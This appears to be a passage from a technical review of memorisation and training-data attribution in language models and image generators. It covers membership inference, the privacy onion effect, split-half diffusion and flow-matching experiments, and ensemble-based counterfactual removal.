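In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much altered copies contribute to memorisation. They generated 100 artificial texts of 100 tokens and inserted each into a different out-of-copyright book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned an already trained model with 1.3 billion parameters on these books.

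Their measure was a membership inference attack, a procedure for guessing whether a model trained on a given text. The attack divided the model's loss on the text by the loss of a second model that had not trained on the books. A low ratio suggested that the first model had trained on the text. The score is the probability that the attack ranks an inserted text above a similar one left out of the books, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

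| Versions of the text in the book | Attack score |
|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.59 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Nine copies with four replaced tokens each therefore had about 90% of the effect of nine additional exact copies. Developers often clean their data by deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens or more, but this misses copies of a 100-token text with four replacements spread evenly through it. Such copies also occur naturally. In The Pile, a widely used open training set, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one further copy that differed in four tokens or fewer.

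Every book in this experiment still contained one exact copy, so the results show that altered copies strengthen memorisation, but not that they can cause it without the original. Liu and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by adding data instead of deleting it. They chose texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have trained on, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google announcement of a quantum chip. From each text they made up to 2,000 altered versions that shared no long run of text with it. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions and prompted them to complete the original.

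Of the several ways they altered the texts, replacing tokens at random worked best. Even when half of the tokens in every version were random, the smallest model completed the original word for word. This is probably because, as in the three altered ferry sentences, about half of the versions have the right token at each position, while the wrong ones are scattered over the whole vocabulary, so the right token is by far the most common. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked, if the test ignored case, because a tokeniser splits "string" and "sTRIng" into different tokens. Cutting the text into excerpts padded with random tokens mostly failed when the excerpts were 25 tokens long, and worked for only some models when they were 100 tokens long.

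The experiment shows that someone could train a model to recite an article and truthfully report that no long passage of it was in the training data. It does not show that models can produce text they had no means of knowing, because the altered data was made from the target text and contained nearly all of its information. Liu and colleagues did not manage to produce the same effect with unaltered, naturally occurring text.

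### What a surviving completion is evidence of

If the counterfactual model completes a deleted text, the deleted copies were not necessary for the completion. They may still have made the completion more probable, or led the full model to produce it after a wider range of prompts. A pass-or-fail test would not detect either effect.

If a model can still complete a text after exact copies are deleted and it is retrained, it may have learned the text from related data. When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the retrained model could still complete 40% of the texts, but it lost most of these once they deleted everything that shared 20 tokens with them. An experimenter who deleted only exact copies could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had worked out the Sixth Amendment for itself. To support such a claim, an experimenter also has to remove paraphrases and partial quotations,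 which is much harder than deleting copies and may mean removing a whole subject.

In a dispute about training data, a publisher cannot prove from a verbatim completion alone that a developer trained on the publisher's web page, because the model may have learned the article from quotations elsewhere. For the same reason, if the developer deletes the page and retrains, the new model may still reproduce the article, even though the page has been removed as thoroughly as possible.

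### The onion effect

Deleting memorised examples also changes how exposed the remaining examples are. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. They trained 200,000 classifiers on random halves of the data, each taking 16 seconds of computing, and ran a membership inference attack on every image. The attack compared a classifier's confidence on the image with that of IN and OUT models, the same two groups used in the memorisation score. The most exposed images were mostly atypical or mislabelled.

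The attack correctly identified 1.5% of the training images when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 images. Most of these successes came from the 5,000 most exposed images. Excluding those from the count, without retraining, reduced the rate to 0.1%, so that was the rate to expect after deleting them. Carlini and colleagues then deleted the 5,000 images, trained new classifiers on the remaining 45,000 and ran the attack again. The rate was 0.6%, because some images that had been safe were now exposed.

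They ruled out several simple explanations:

- Two separate sets of 100,000 classifiers gave almost identical scores, so measurement noise was not the cause.
- Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the success of the attack nearly unchanged, so the smaller training set was not the cause either.
- The effect remained after they removed 5,275 duplicates from the dataset.
- The classifiers might have had room for a limited number of odd images and filled the space with new ones. But when the researchers replaced the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another dataset, the remaining images were no safer.

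Carlini and colleagues favour the explanation that outliers hide other outliers near them. They looked at ten images that had become much more exposed and had no duplicates in the data. They measured exposure as the attack's advantage over guessing, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average for these images had risen from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 most influential images for each one, instead of all 5,000, produced more than half of that rise. For ten images chosen at random, deleting the 25 most influential raised the advantage by only 0.08.

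A memorisation score therefore depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the example itself. Near-duplicates are known to lower a text's score, and Carlini and colleagues showed that merely similar images can lower one another's scores too. Someone whose data is found to be safe in an audit may lose that protection when other people have their data deleted, so an audit needs repeating whenever the training data changes.

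These experiments used only classifiers. Liu and colleagues came close to a test on generative models when they deleted the texts a language model had memorised and retrained it, but they tested only the deleted texts. To look for an onion effect, an experimenter would count the remaining texts that the counterfactual model completes and the full model does not, and compare that number with how many texts are newly completed when only the seed changes.

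An onion effect in language models could appear in memorisation scores but not in a count of recited texts, because deleting one of two similar texts should raise the other's memorisation score while making the model less likely to recite it.

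## Removing half the images, or a whole group, from an image generator

The deletions in the last section removed less than a third of the training data, and usually far less. Researchers studying image generators have withheld half of the images at once, or every image of one kind. Two diffusion models trained on sets with no images in common can turn the same noise into almost the same face, if the sets are large enough.

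### Two models with no images in common

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, found this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They shrank the photographs to 80 by 80 pixels, drew two sets with no image in common and trained a diffusion model on each. They then gave both models the same noise and compared the two outputs with each other and with the nearest image in each model's training set. They repeated this with training sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images.

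Each model here is trained on only part of the data. It serves as the other's counterfactual by showing what the same noise produces without any of the other's training images. If both models produce the same picture, no single image in either set was necessary for it.

With up to 100 images per set, each model copied images from its own set, so the two outputs had little in common. With 1,000, an output still resembled one training image but had distortions in places. With 100,000, the two models drew nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which treats two images as lists of pixel values a and b:

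similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A similarity of 1 means that two images are identical except for an overall change of scale. The results are presented as histograms, not averages. As the training sets grow, the similarity between the two models' images rises towards 1, while their similarity to the nearest training image falls.

Photographs of bedrooms gave the same result. With 100 bedrooms per set, the models stitched together patches of training images. With 100,000, models trained on different sets produced nearly the same images. At 32 by 32 pixels, sets of 20,000 were enough for a smaller network, with 700,000 weights, to do this. The number of images needed depends on the network, the size of the pictures and their subject.

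The agreement is not perfect even for the largest training sets. The two models generated different faces from one of the noise samples that Kadkhodaie and colleagues show, and their generation paths diverged about halfway through.

Before training, the researchers removed images with a similarity above 0.95 to another image. Without this step, copies of one photograph could have ended up in both sets. The filter would not have removed different photographs of the same celebrity, so the same people may still have appeared in both sets.

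### Copying from small training sets

Researchers already knew that copying becomes rarer as training sets grow. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained models on 300 and 3,000 CelebA images and used an existing model trained on a full set of 30,000. They generated 10,000 images with each model and looked for the training image closest to each one. For comparison, they measured how close the training images were to one another.

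Most images from the model trained on 300 images were near copies of its training images. The model trained on 3,000 images still copied, but infrequently. Images from the model trained on 30,000 were, on average, no closer to the training images than the training images were to each other.

Somepalli and colleagues had no counterfactual model, so they could only check whether generated images resembled training images. A generated face might depend heavily on a few training images without looking like any of them. The split-half experiment rules out such dependence for faces on which both models agree.

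A large collection does not prevent copying if it contains many duplicates. Somepalli and colleagues also generated 9,000 images with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on more than two billion images. About 1.9% of them scored above 0.5 on a copy-detection measure, a level at which they saw a lot of copying. They searched only 12 million of the training images, so the true share is probably higher. The training images behind these close matches appeared 34 times each on average, compared with fewer than 12 for an image picked at random.

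In a split-half experiment without a filter for duplicates, both models could memorise such a picture and agree for that reason alone.

### What the two models share

If duplicates are not the cause, the agreement can come from the data or the network. Both sets may contain the same general structure, such as where the eyes sit in a face. The network and its training procedure may also make certain pictures more likely whatever the training images are, a tendency researchers call inductive bias.

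Agreement between models trained on different halves of the images does not show that either model is accurate. Two networks that ignored their training data and always drew a grey square would agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's variance, which is how much it changes with the choice of training images, from its bias, which is how far it is from the truth for other reasons. The split-half experiment measures only variance. The realistic look of the faces suggests that the bias is small, but a model can draw realistic faces and still draw some kinds far too often.

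Two further experiments show that what a model learns depends on the network as well as the training images. In one, Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of 100,000 faces, all in the same way. Anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it, so an ideal model would remove noise from the scrambled faces just as well as from the originals. The network did much worse on the scrambled faces, presumably because it relies on neighbouring pixels being related.

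In the other experiment, each training image showed a single disk, and the images varied only in the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. An ideal model would treat every other kind of variation as noise, but the network also kept wave-like patterns along the disk's edge and across the background. Similar patterns appear in the models trained on faces, where they are useful. Two such networks would both keep these patterns even if their training images had nothing in common.

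### Why two halves give the same picture

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, explain much of the agreement with two simple properties of the data. One is the average image, μ. The other is the covariance, Σ, a table of how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. A model that is limited to a linear formula can learn only these two things. Its best estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image x is

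D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix.

The covariance defines a set of patterns, called principal components, and the formula acts on each one separately. For faces, these patterns might include the overall brightness or light from one side. If a pattern has variance λ among the training images, the model keeps a share λ/(λ + σ²) of that pattern in the noisy image and discards the rest as noise. When σ² is 1, it keeps 99% of a pattern with variance 99 and about 1% of a pattern with variance 0.01.

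Repeating this from pure noise down to a clean image multiplies the starting amount of each pattern by √(λ/(λ + σ_T²)), where σ_T² is the variance of the starting noise. The final picture therefore depends only on the starting noise, the average image and the covariance. Two random halves of a large collection have almost the same average and covariance, so they give almost the same picture from the same starting noise.

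Wang and colleagues tested this on two sets of 30,000 faces from FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, at 32 by 32 pixels. They trained two kinds of network on each set and generated images from 512 starting noises. Starting from the same noise, networks trained on different sets generated images that were closer to each other than to their nearest training images. The linear formula gave almost identical images for both sets, and these looked similar to the networks' images.

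They then deliberately split the images so that the two sets differed in their average or variance along one principal component. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because removing the shared statistics also removed much of the agreement.

The linear formula explains only part of the agreement. Pictures closer to its prediction agreed better across the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Networks also learn structure that an average and a covariance leave out, and their outputs agree less closely across the two sets than the formula's do.

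The same theory describes what happens when there are too few images to estimate the covariance well. On average, the model then behaves as if the noise had a larger variance κ, which solves

κ − σ² = (d/n) × κ × (average of λ/(λ + κ) over all patterns),

where d is the number of values in an image and n is the number of training images. Suppose every pattern has variance 1 and the noise variance is also 1. The model should keep half of each pattern. If n equals d, then κ is 1.62 and the model keeps only 38%. With ten times as many images, κ is 1.05 and it keeps 49%. A model trained on too few images therefore pulls its pictures towards the average face, and loses patterns with little variance first.

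The theory also predicts which patterns models trained on the two halves will disagree about. For a pattern with variance λ, the disagreement is proportional to λ/(λ + κ)², which is largest when λ equals κ. Because κ rises with the noise level, the models differ most in broad patterns, such as the shading of a face, when the noise is heavy, and in fine detail when it is light. With enough images, the variance of these differences is roughly inversely proportional to the number of images.

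### Disagreement over fine detail

In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) looked for disagreement between the two models under light noise. They repeated the split-half experiment with 100,000 faces per set and again found that the models agreed when they started from pure noise. They then added a small amount of noise to 200 clean photographs, gave the noisy photographs to both models and compared the directions in which the models changed them.

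Under heavy noise, with a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white, the directions were very similar. When the standard deviation was a thousandth of that range, their cosine similarity was only 0.55. When the two models started from lightly noised photographs, their images also diverged as denoising went on, although the results still looked alike.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues concluded that the two models learn essentially the same function. This result shows that the claim is too strong, but it does not contradict their pictures. Their procedure for generating faces stopped when the noise reached 0.05 of the range, so it never used the models at the level where the similarity was 0.55. The models were also poor at removing such light noise. At 0.05 they brought a photograph only slightly closer to the original, and below that they moved it further away, so some of the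 disagreement is between two models that are both wrong.

Pavlova and Wei also found a way to detect copying without generating images from pure noise. They added noise to a photograph, had the model remove it, and repeated the process. A model trained on ten images returned to almost the same picture each time. Even when the photograph was new to it, the model seemed to settle on one of its ten training images. The model trained on 100,000 images did not do this.

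### The noise added during generation

Kadkhodaie and colleagues say their two face models start from the same noise. But their procedure also adds a little noise at every step, and both models received the same additions. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) used the original face models and varied the starting noise and the added noise separately.

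The final faces from two runs had an average similarity of 0.91 when the runs had the same added noise and 0.02 when they had different added noise. The starting noise had little effect. With the same added noise, the similarity was 0.93 for runs that also had the same starting noise and 0.89 for runs that did not.

Even a single model generates different faces from different noise, so the figure of 0.02 does not show that the two models learned different things.

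This result makes the models' agreement weaker evidence of what they learned, because shared noise can lead two models to similar pictures. Even when the runs started from different noise, the similarity of the unfinished images rose to almost 1 within about 20 of the 250 steps. The images were still mostly noise at that stage, and both runs had since received the same noise, so they would look alike whatever the models had learned. The finished faces are better evidence because most of the noise is gone.

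Agreement without any added noise is even more convincing. Wang and colleagues found it in their FFHQ experiment, where the starting noise was the only random input, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues found it with the small bedroom pictures. The central result therefore does not depend on added noise.

A second experiment by Emmerling and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the earlier ones. They trained two models on separate sets of only 500 butterfly photographs each, and these models also produced very similar images when given the same added noise. The results for faces suggest that models trained on so few images should have copied from their own sets.

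One possible reason is that the butterfly models had not trained long enough to memorise anything. They went through their images 50 times, compared with 1,000 for the face models. Emmerling and colleagues report that the butterfly models removed noise poorly in the early steps, which also gave the shared noise more time to influence the images. Butterflies may also vary less than faces.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same added noise to two models trained on different subjects, such as faces and bedrooms. Any resemblance between their pictures could not come from a shared subject. Until someone runs this experiment, agreement between small models that share added noise is weak evidence that they have learned the same structure from their data.

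The effect of the added noise also depends on when it is added. Emmerling and colleagues divided the noise sequence into five equal parts and replaced one part at a time. Replacing the first or last fifth changed the final face least, because the early steps produce much the same blurred face whatever the noise, and the face is already settled by the last steps. The middle steps determine which face appears. This fits the earlier case where the two models' paths separated about halfway.

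### Removing half of the images from a flow-matching model

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. The network learns which direction to move, and how fast, at every point between noise and image. It generates an image by following those directions from the starting noise. It usually adds no more noise along the way, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

In *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) removed half of the images from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity photographs, and compared models trained on the remaining half with one trained on the full set. They chose which half to keep in nine ways. One was random, and the others used measures such as an image's loss or its position in a cluster of similar images.

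ArcFace, a network built to recognise people, scored the similarity between faces generated from the same noise by the full model and by a model trained on a subset of the images. Over about 4,000 pairs, the average similarity was between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the rule for choosing which training images to keep. Unrelated pairs scored 0.37. Keeping the images with the highest loss made the generated pictures visibly worse, but their similarity was still 0.80, so ArcFace similarity is a poor measure of image quality.

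An extended version of the study, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, adds the comparison that makes these numbers meaningful. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds had a similarity of 0.80. Removing half of the images therefore changed the faces about as much as changing the seed. The two studies made several other changes, which the same measure puts on one scale:

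| What differs between the two models | Average face similarity |
|---|---|
| Training seed only | 0.80 |
| Half of the images removed from one model | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Two halves with no image in common | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| One model trained without images classified as male | 0.76 |
| One model trained without images classified as female | 0.58 |
| One model trained on FFHQ instead of CelebA-HQ | 0.58 |
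| Autoencoder retrained with another seed | 0.32 |
| Nothing shared (unrelated pairs) | 0.34 to 0.37 |

Models trained on separate halves agreed slightly less than models trained on the full set with different seeds, which suggests that the choice of images has some effect. But the models trained on halves also had half as many training images. A fairer baseline would be two models trained on the same half with different seeds, which might score below 0.80.

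These are averages, and individual pairs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the average could stay the same even if a few faces depended strongly on the missing images.

The autoencoder in the table is a separate network that compresses each photograph into a short code and turns codes back into photographs. The flow-matching model works only with the codes. Retraining the autoencoder with another seed changes what the codes mean, so the similarity falls to the level of unrelated faces. Two models compared this way therefore have to share an autoencoder.

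Sharing an autoencoder makes the removal incomplete. If two models learn from separate halves but share an autoencoder trained on CelebA-HQ, the autoencoder must have trained on images missing from at least one half. The classifiers in which Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer had the same flaw. The shared autoencoder is probably not the main reason the two models agree, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues found similar agreement between models that work directly on pixels.

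Briq and colleagues offer an explanation based on the exact solution to the flow-matching task. For a finite training set with images x¹ to xⁿ, the ideal velocity at a point x and time t, where t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), is

v(x, t) = Σ wᵢ (xⁱ − x)/(1 − t).

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the training images that are closest to x after being multiplied by t. One image usually has most of the weight from early in the path, and the path ends at that image. Briq and colleagues used this formula to calculate paths after removing up to 90% of the images at random. Of the paths whose original final image had not been removed, fewer than 3% ended at a different image.

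This explains why removing other images seldom diverts a path. It cannot explain why models trained on separate halves agree, because a model that followed the formula exactly would only reproduce its own training images, and the halves share none. The shared average and covariance are a more likely reason.

### Withholding all images of one gender

A random half still contains every common type of face. To remove a type entirely, Briq and colleagues used an image classifier to label each CelebA-HQ photograph as female or male, which they describe as a technical simplification. The classifier labelled about 67% as female. They trained one model on only the female photographs and another on only the male ones, and compared each with the full model.

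Given the same noise, the reduced model drew a face similar to the full model's if that face belonged to the group still in the training data. When the full model drew someone from the removed group, the reduced model drew a clearly different face from the remaining group. The average similarity to the full model was 0.76 for the female-only model and 0.58 for the male-only model. The male-only model scored lower largely because the full model draws about twice as many women as men, so removing the women changes more of its pictures.

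The description of which faces changed comes from looking at the images, and the averages combine affected and unaffected faces. If the unaffected faces matched as well as those from two seeds (0.80), and the affected ones were no more alike than unrelated faces (0.37), the averages would be 0.66 and 0.51. The measured averages are higher, so the affected faces probably keep some resemblance to the originals, or the unaffected ones match better than those from two seeds.

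Removing one gender therefore had an effect that removing a random half of the images did not, even though the female-only model lost only a third of its data. After the random removal, similar faces remained that could take the place of the missing ones, but none remained after a whole gender was removed. An experimenter who wants to know what a generator learned from one kind of image has to remove every image of that kind. The number of images removed does not reliably predict the size of the effect.

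### Leaving out one cluster at a time

Gender divides the photographs into only two groups. Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, used smaller groups to ask which group a particular picture depended on most. They sorted 28,000 CelebA-HQ faces into 12 clusters of similar images, then trained 60 counterfactual models, each without one cluster, using five seeds per cluster.

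For each of 512 generated pictures, they gave every counterfactual model the same starting noise as the full model. They measured the effect of leaving out cluster k as

Eₖ = |x₋ₖ − x| / √d,

where x is the full model's output, x₋ₖ is the output of the model trained without cluster k, and d is the number of values in the output. Both outputs are codes, before the decoder turns them into pictures. The cluster with the largest Eₖ counts as the most influential one for that picture.

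The answer depended heavily on the random seed. Two sets of counterfactual models that differed only in their seeds gave the same cluster for 25% of the pictures, compared with 8.3% (one in twelve) for guessing. The rankings of all 12 clusters had a correlation of only about 0.15 between seeds. An experimenter who trained one model per cluster would get a definite answer for every picture, but most of those answers would change with a different seed.

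Briq and colleagues therefore averaged each cluster's effect over the five seeds. With one seed, the most influential cluster had an average effect of 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a cluster picked at random. Averaging over seeds changed these figures to 0.72 and 0.58. The top cluster's lead fell from 0.21 to 0.13, so about a third of it had come from picking the largest of 12 partly random numbers. With more seeds, the lead might fall further. Methods that predict such effects without retraining also looked more accurate against the averaged results, so some of their apparent errors had been errors in the single-seed results used to check them.

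### Subtracting the difference between two seeds

Averaging distances makes the ranking more stable, but chance differences between the two models' training runs still raise Eₖ. Distances cannot be negative, so these differences do not cancel out in the average. Eₖ would be well above zero even for a cluster with no influence, so the 0.58 for a random cluster does not show that a typical cluster matters.

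To find the part due to removal, the experimenter also needs the distance between two full models with different seeds. If all of the runs are independent, then on average

(full to counterfactual)² = (effect of removal)² + V₁ + V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the full and counterfactual models' outputs over seeds. For two full models, the average squared distance is 2V₁. If the two variances are about equal, subtracting one squared distance from the other leaves the effect of removal.

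Suppose two full models differ by 0.50 on average (an invented figure), and a full model and a counterfactual model differ by 0.58. The effect of removal is then √(0.58² − 0.50²), or about 0.29, which is half the raw distance. If two full models also differed by 0.58, there would be no evidence of any effect.

The subtraction does not work if the full and counterfactual models share a seed, because their chance differences are then related. The experimenter can instead keep the same seed, remove a random set of images the same size as the cluster, and see whether removing the cluster has a larger effect. This also controls for the smaller training set, as the random deletions by Carlini and colleagues did.

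Removing fewer images makes the effect harder to detect, because the effect usually shrinks while chance differences between models stay about the same size. Measuring the effect of one person's photographs, or of a single image, by retraining from scratch can therefore take far more models than the 60 that Briq and colleagues trained.

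## Switching off the parts of a model that saw an image

Leave-one-out retraining of an image generator requires a new model trained without each image, and several such models per image to distinguish its effect from chance. Dai and Gifford avoid this retraining by building a generator from separately trained parts. To remove an image, they switch off every part trained on it and generate the picture again with the remaining parts. They found that with enough training images, removing any one image, or all the images of one person or artist, often makes hardly any difference to a given picture.

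### Averaging many diffusion models

Their generator is a diffusion ensemble. It contains n complete diffusion models, called components, and each component trains on its own selection of the images. At every step of generation, all the components receive the same noisy image x, and each estimates the noise in it. The ensemble then works with the average:

average estimate = (e₁(x) + e₂(x) + … + eₙ(x)) / n.

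The rest works as in an ordinary diffusion model. To remove a unit, the experimenter averages only over the components that never trained on it. This smaller ensemble then generates the counterfactual picture from the same sampling noise and, if there is one, the same prompt.

The missing unit cannot have influenced the remaining components' weights, so the removal is complete, whereas gradient-based methods only estimate the unit's effect. The experimenter can also reverse the removal by switching the components back on, then remove the next unit straight away.

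### Removing one unit and no other

Dai and Gifford let the components' shares of the collection overlap, because if the shares were separate, removing one image would also remove all the others in its share. They give each unit a code, a row of 0s and 1s with one position for each component. A 1 in the third position means that component 3 trains on the unit. Every code has the same number of 1s, and no two units have the same code.

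With four components, and two components for each unit, there are codes for six units:

| Unit | Code | Components that train on it | Components left after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

Removing A switches off components 1 and 2. Component 3 trained on B, D and F, and component 4 trained on C, E and F, so all five other units are still represented.

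*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) proves that this works for any number of units. A second unit would disappear along with A only if A had all of its components. Since both units have the same number of components, their components would then be identical and they would share a code, but no two units do.

The number of available codes grows very quickly with the number of components. If half of the positions are 1s, 20 components allow 184,756 distinct codes and 22 allow 705,432. (Most of the ensembles in the 2024 paper had 22 components, and a few had 24.) By the same arithmetic, 33 components would be enough for a billion units, whereas leave-one-out retraining would need a billion models.

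This method saves on training, but the experimenter still has to generate a new picture for each unit. With 50,000 units, this took Dai and Gifford a few days for a single picture. In 2023 they estimated that an ensemble takes 10 to 50 times the resources of one diffusion model to train and run. The developer also has to plan for removal before training starts, so the method doesn't work on existing image generators.

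All the other units remain after a removal, but their weights are no longer equal. With A removed, F is in both of the remaining components, while B, C, D and E are in one each. The 2023 paper also proves that keeping the weights equal after every removal would require at least as many components as units. That would take at least as much computation as retraining.

### The counterfactual radius

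Removing every unit in turn gives a set of alternatives to one generated picture. The counterfactual radius is the distance from the original picture to the alternative that differs from it most:

radius(y) = the largest value of d(y, y₋ₛ) over all units s,

where y is the original picture, y₋ₛ is the picture generated without unit s, and d is a measure of distance. The definition uses the largest distance because one influential unit is enough to make a picture attributable. If even the largest change is negligible, Dai and Gifford call the picture unattributable.

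They measured distance both in pixels, after scaling all pictures to the same size, and in content, using a network called OpenCLIP.

The study covered 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. These were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA, and the art collections MetFaces and ArtBench. The unit was one image for 16 ensembles, all the photographs of one person for six, and all the works of one artist for two. Dai and Gifford generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and averaged their radii.

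The average radius fell as the training sets grew, which they named attribution decay. They fitted a power law:

average radius ≈ c × N^(−b),

where N is the number of training images and c and b are constants chosen to fit the data. Under a power law, multiplying the training set by some factor always divides the radius by the same amount. If b were 1/2, for example, a hundred times as many images would give a tenth of the radius. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation between ensembles in pixel distance (an R² of 0.85) and 59% in OpenCLIP distance.

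Some of that fit may come from differences between the collections. The largest sets contained only celebrity photographs, and the smallest were mostly small images of digits and clothes. The evidence for artists has the same weakness, since it comes from two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 works from MetFaces and the other on 50,000 works from ArtBench.

Dai and Gifford illustrate the difference with a picture generated by each art ensemble. The training image closest to the smaller ensemble's picture was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing everything by Campin changed the picture considerably. The training image closest to the larger ensemble's picture was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work left the picture almost unchanged.

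### Checking other explanations for the decay

A smaller radius could have explanations other than single images mattering less. Dai and Gifford tested several of them by training more models on a smaller and a larger set from the same collection.

| Other explanation | Test | Training sets compared |
|---|---|---|
| The decay comes from switching off components | Retrain from scratch without each image | 256 and 1,024 digits |
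| One unit is a smaller share of a larger set | Always divide the data into 96 units | 256 and 8,192 digits |
| Models see each image fewer times in a larger set | Use the same number of passes for both sets | 10,627 and 162,770 faces |
| The decay occurs only without prompts | Generate from text prompts | 712 and 162,770 faces |
| The decay occurs only without prompts | Ask for a particular digit | 256 and 8,192 digits |

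The radius was smaller for the larger set in every test, on both measures of distance. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

In the test with 96 units, each unit contained about three digits in the small set and about 85 in the large one. Removing 85 digits from the large set changed the pictures less than removing three from the small set, although both were the same share of the data. So the shrinking share of each unit cannot fully explain the decay.

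Using the largest distance cannot explain the decay either. When each image is a unit, a larger training set has more alternatives to choose from, which by itself would raise the largest distance. The median distance also fell as the training set grew, though less clearly.

### Fourteen digits that no removal changed

A radius of exactly zero hardly ever occurs when pixels can take any value, because small random effects always change something. To find out whether it can occur, Dai and Gifford rounded every pixel in MNIST to black or white and trained an ensemble on the result. Of 3,731 digits it generated, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that every removal gave exactly the same image.

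In Dai and Gifford's 2024 paper, the ensemble trained on 59,984 digits in 190 random groups. Each removal took out about 316 digits at once, which made it harder for a picture to stay unchanged. Two other features of the set-up made it easier. Each component trained on a tenth of the data instead of half, so only two of the 20 components had seen any given group, and removing that group left the other 18 in place. Rounding to black or white also hid any change too small to push a pixel across the threshold. The 14 digits prove that completely unattributable pictures exist, but their rate of 0.4% is weak evidence of how common such pictures would be in colour.

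### When the most similar image was not needed

The simplest way to attribute a generated picture is to find the training image that resembles it most. Dai and Gifford tested this method by removing the unit that contained the most similar image and generating the picture again. If the new picture still resembled the removed unit more than any other, they counted the attribution as false, because the resemblance had not depended on training on that unit.

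Chance can also change which unit is the most similar, so they needed a correction. They repeated the test with a randomly chosen unit and divided one result by the other:

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂.

Here p₁ is the share of pictures whose most similar unit stays the same when that unit is removed, and p₂ is the share for which it stays the same when a random other unit is removed. If 60 out of 100 pictures keep the same most similar unit in the first test and 80 do in the second, the rate is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Dividing by p₂ accounts for the 20 pictures whose result changes even when a random other unit is removed.

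The division is correct only if false attributions are as likely as true ones to survive chance effects, and they may well not be. A picture with many similar training images is more likely to have a false attribution, and a small chance effect is also more likely to change which image it is attributed to. Suppose half of the pictures are like this, with attributions that are always false and survive chance 60% of the time. The other half have attributions that are false half the time and always survive chance. Then p₁ is 0.55 and p₂ is 0.80, which gives a rate of 0.69 when the true share of false attributions is 0.75, so the formula makes similarity look more reliable than it is.

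Larger training sets had higher false attribution rates. Dai and Gifford also trained 62 ensembles of different sizes on MNIST and another 62 on Fashion-MNIST, and tested each with 1,024 pictures. The rate rose almost steadily with the number of images in both datasets, but faster in one than the other. Paul Melcher, who has spent more than 20 years in image licensing, writes in the Kaptur blog post *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* that the rate approaches 1 in the largest sets.

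The 2024 paper found the same pattern by ranking training images by how much removing each one changed a picture. The image most similar to the picture tended to rank above most others in small training sets, but its rank was close to random in large ones.

An attribution is "false" here only in the narrow sense that removing the training image leaves the output unchanged. If the training data contains two copies of a photograph and the ensemble reproduces it, removing one copy doesn't change the output, so the attribution to that copy counts as false even though the output came from the photograph.

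### The ensemble shrinks as well

Switching off components to remove a unit also makes the ensemble smaller, and that alone may change a picture. In most of the ensembles, each component trained on about half of the data, so every removal switches off about half of the components.

In their 2023 paper, Dai and Gifford trained seven components on seven kinds of handwritten digit, using each kind to train three of them. When they switched off the three components trained on the kind of digit in a generated picture, the new picture showed a different digit 93% of the time. When they switched off the three trained on some other kind, the digit still changed 43% of the time. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of that 43% came from the missing data and how much from having four components instead of seven.

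Larger ensembles also have this problem, though less severely. Suppose the components' estimates scatter independently around a common value with standard deviation σ, and the missing unit has no influence at all. Switching off half of n components then typically moves the average by σ/√n, which is 0.21σ for 22 components. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that models trained on separate halves of a large collection come to agree, so σ should fall as training sets grow. The radius would then shrink too, even if no single image had ever influenced the output.

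This makes the decay curve hard to interpret, but it does not undermine the result for large training sets. Shrinking the ensemble generally increases the radius, so a small radius is still good evidence that no single unit was needed, while a large one is much weaker evidence that a single unit was needed.

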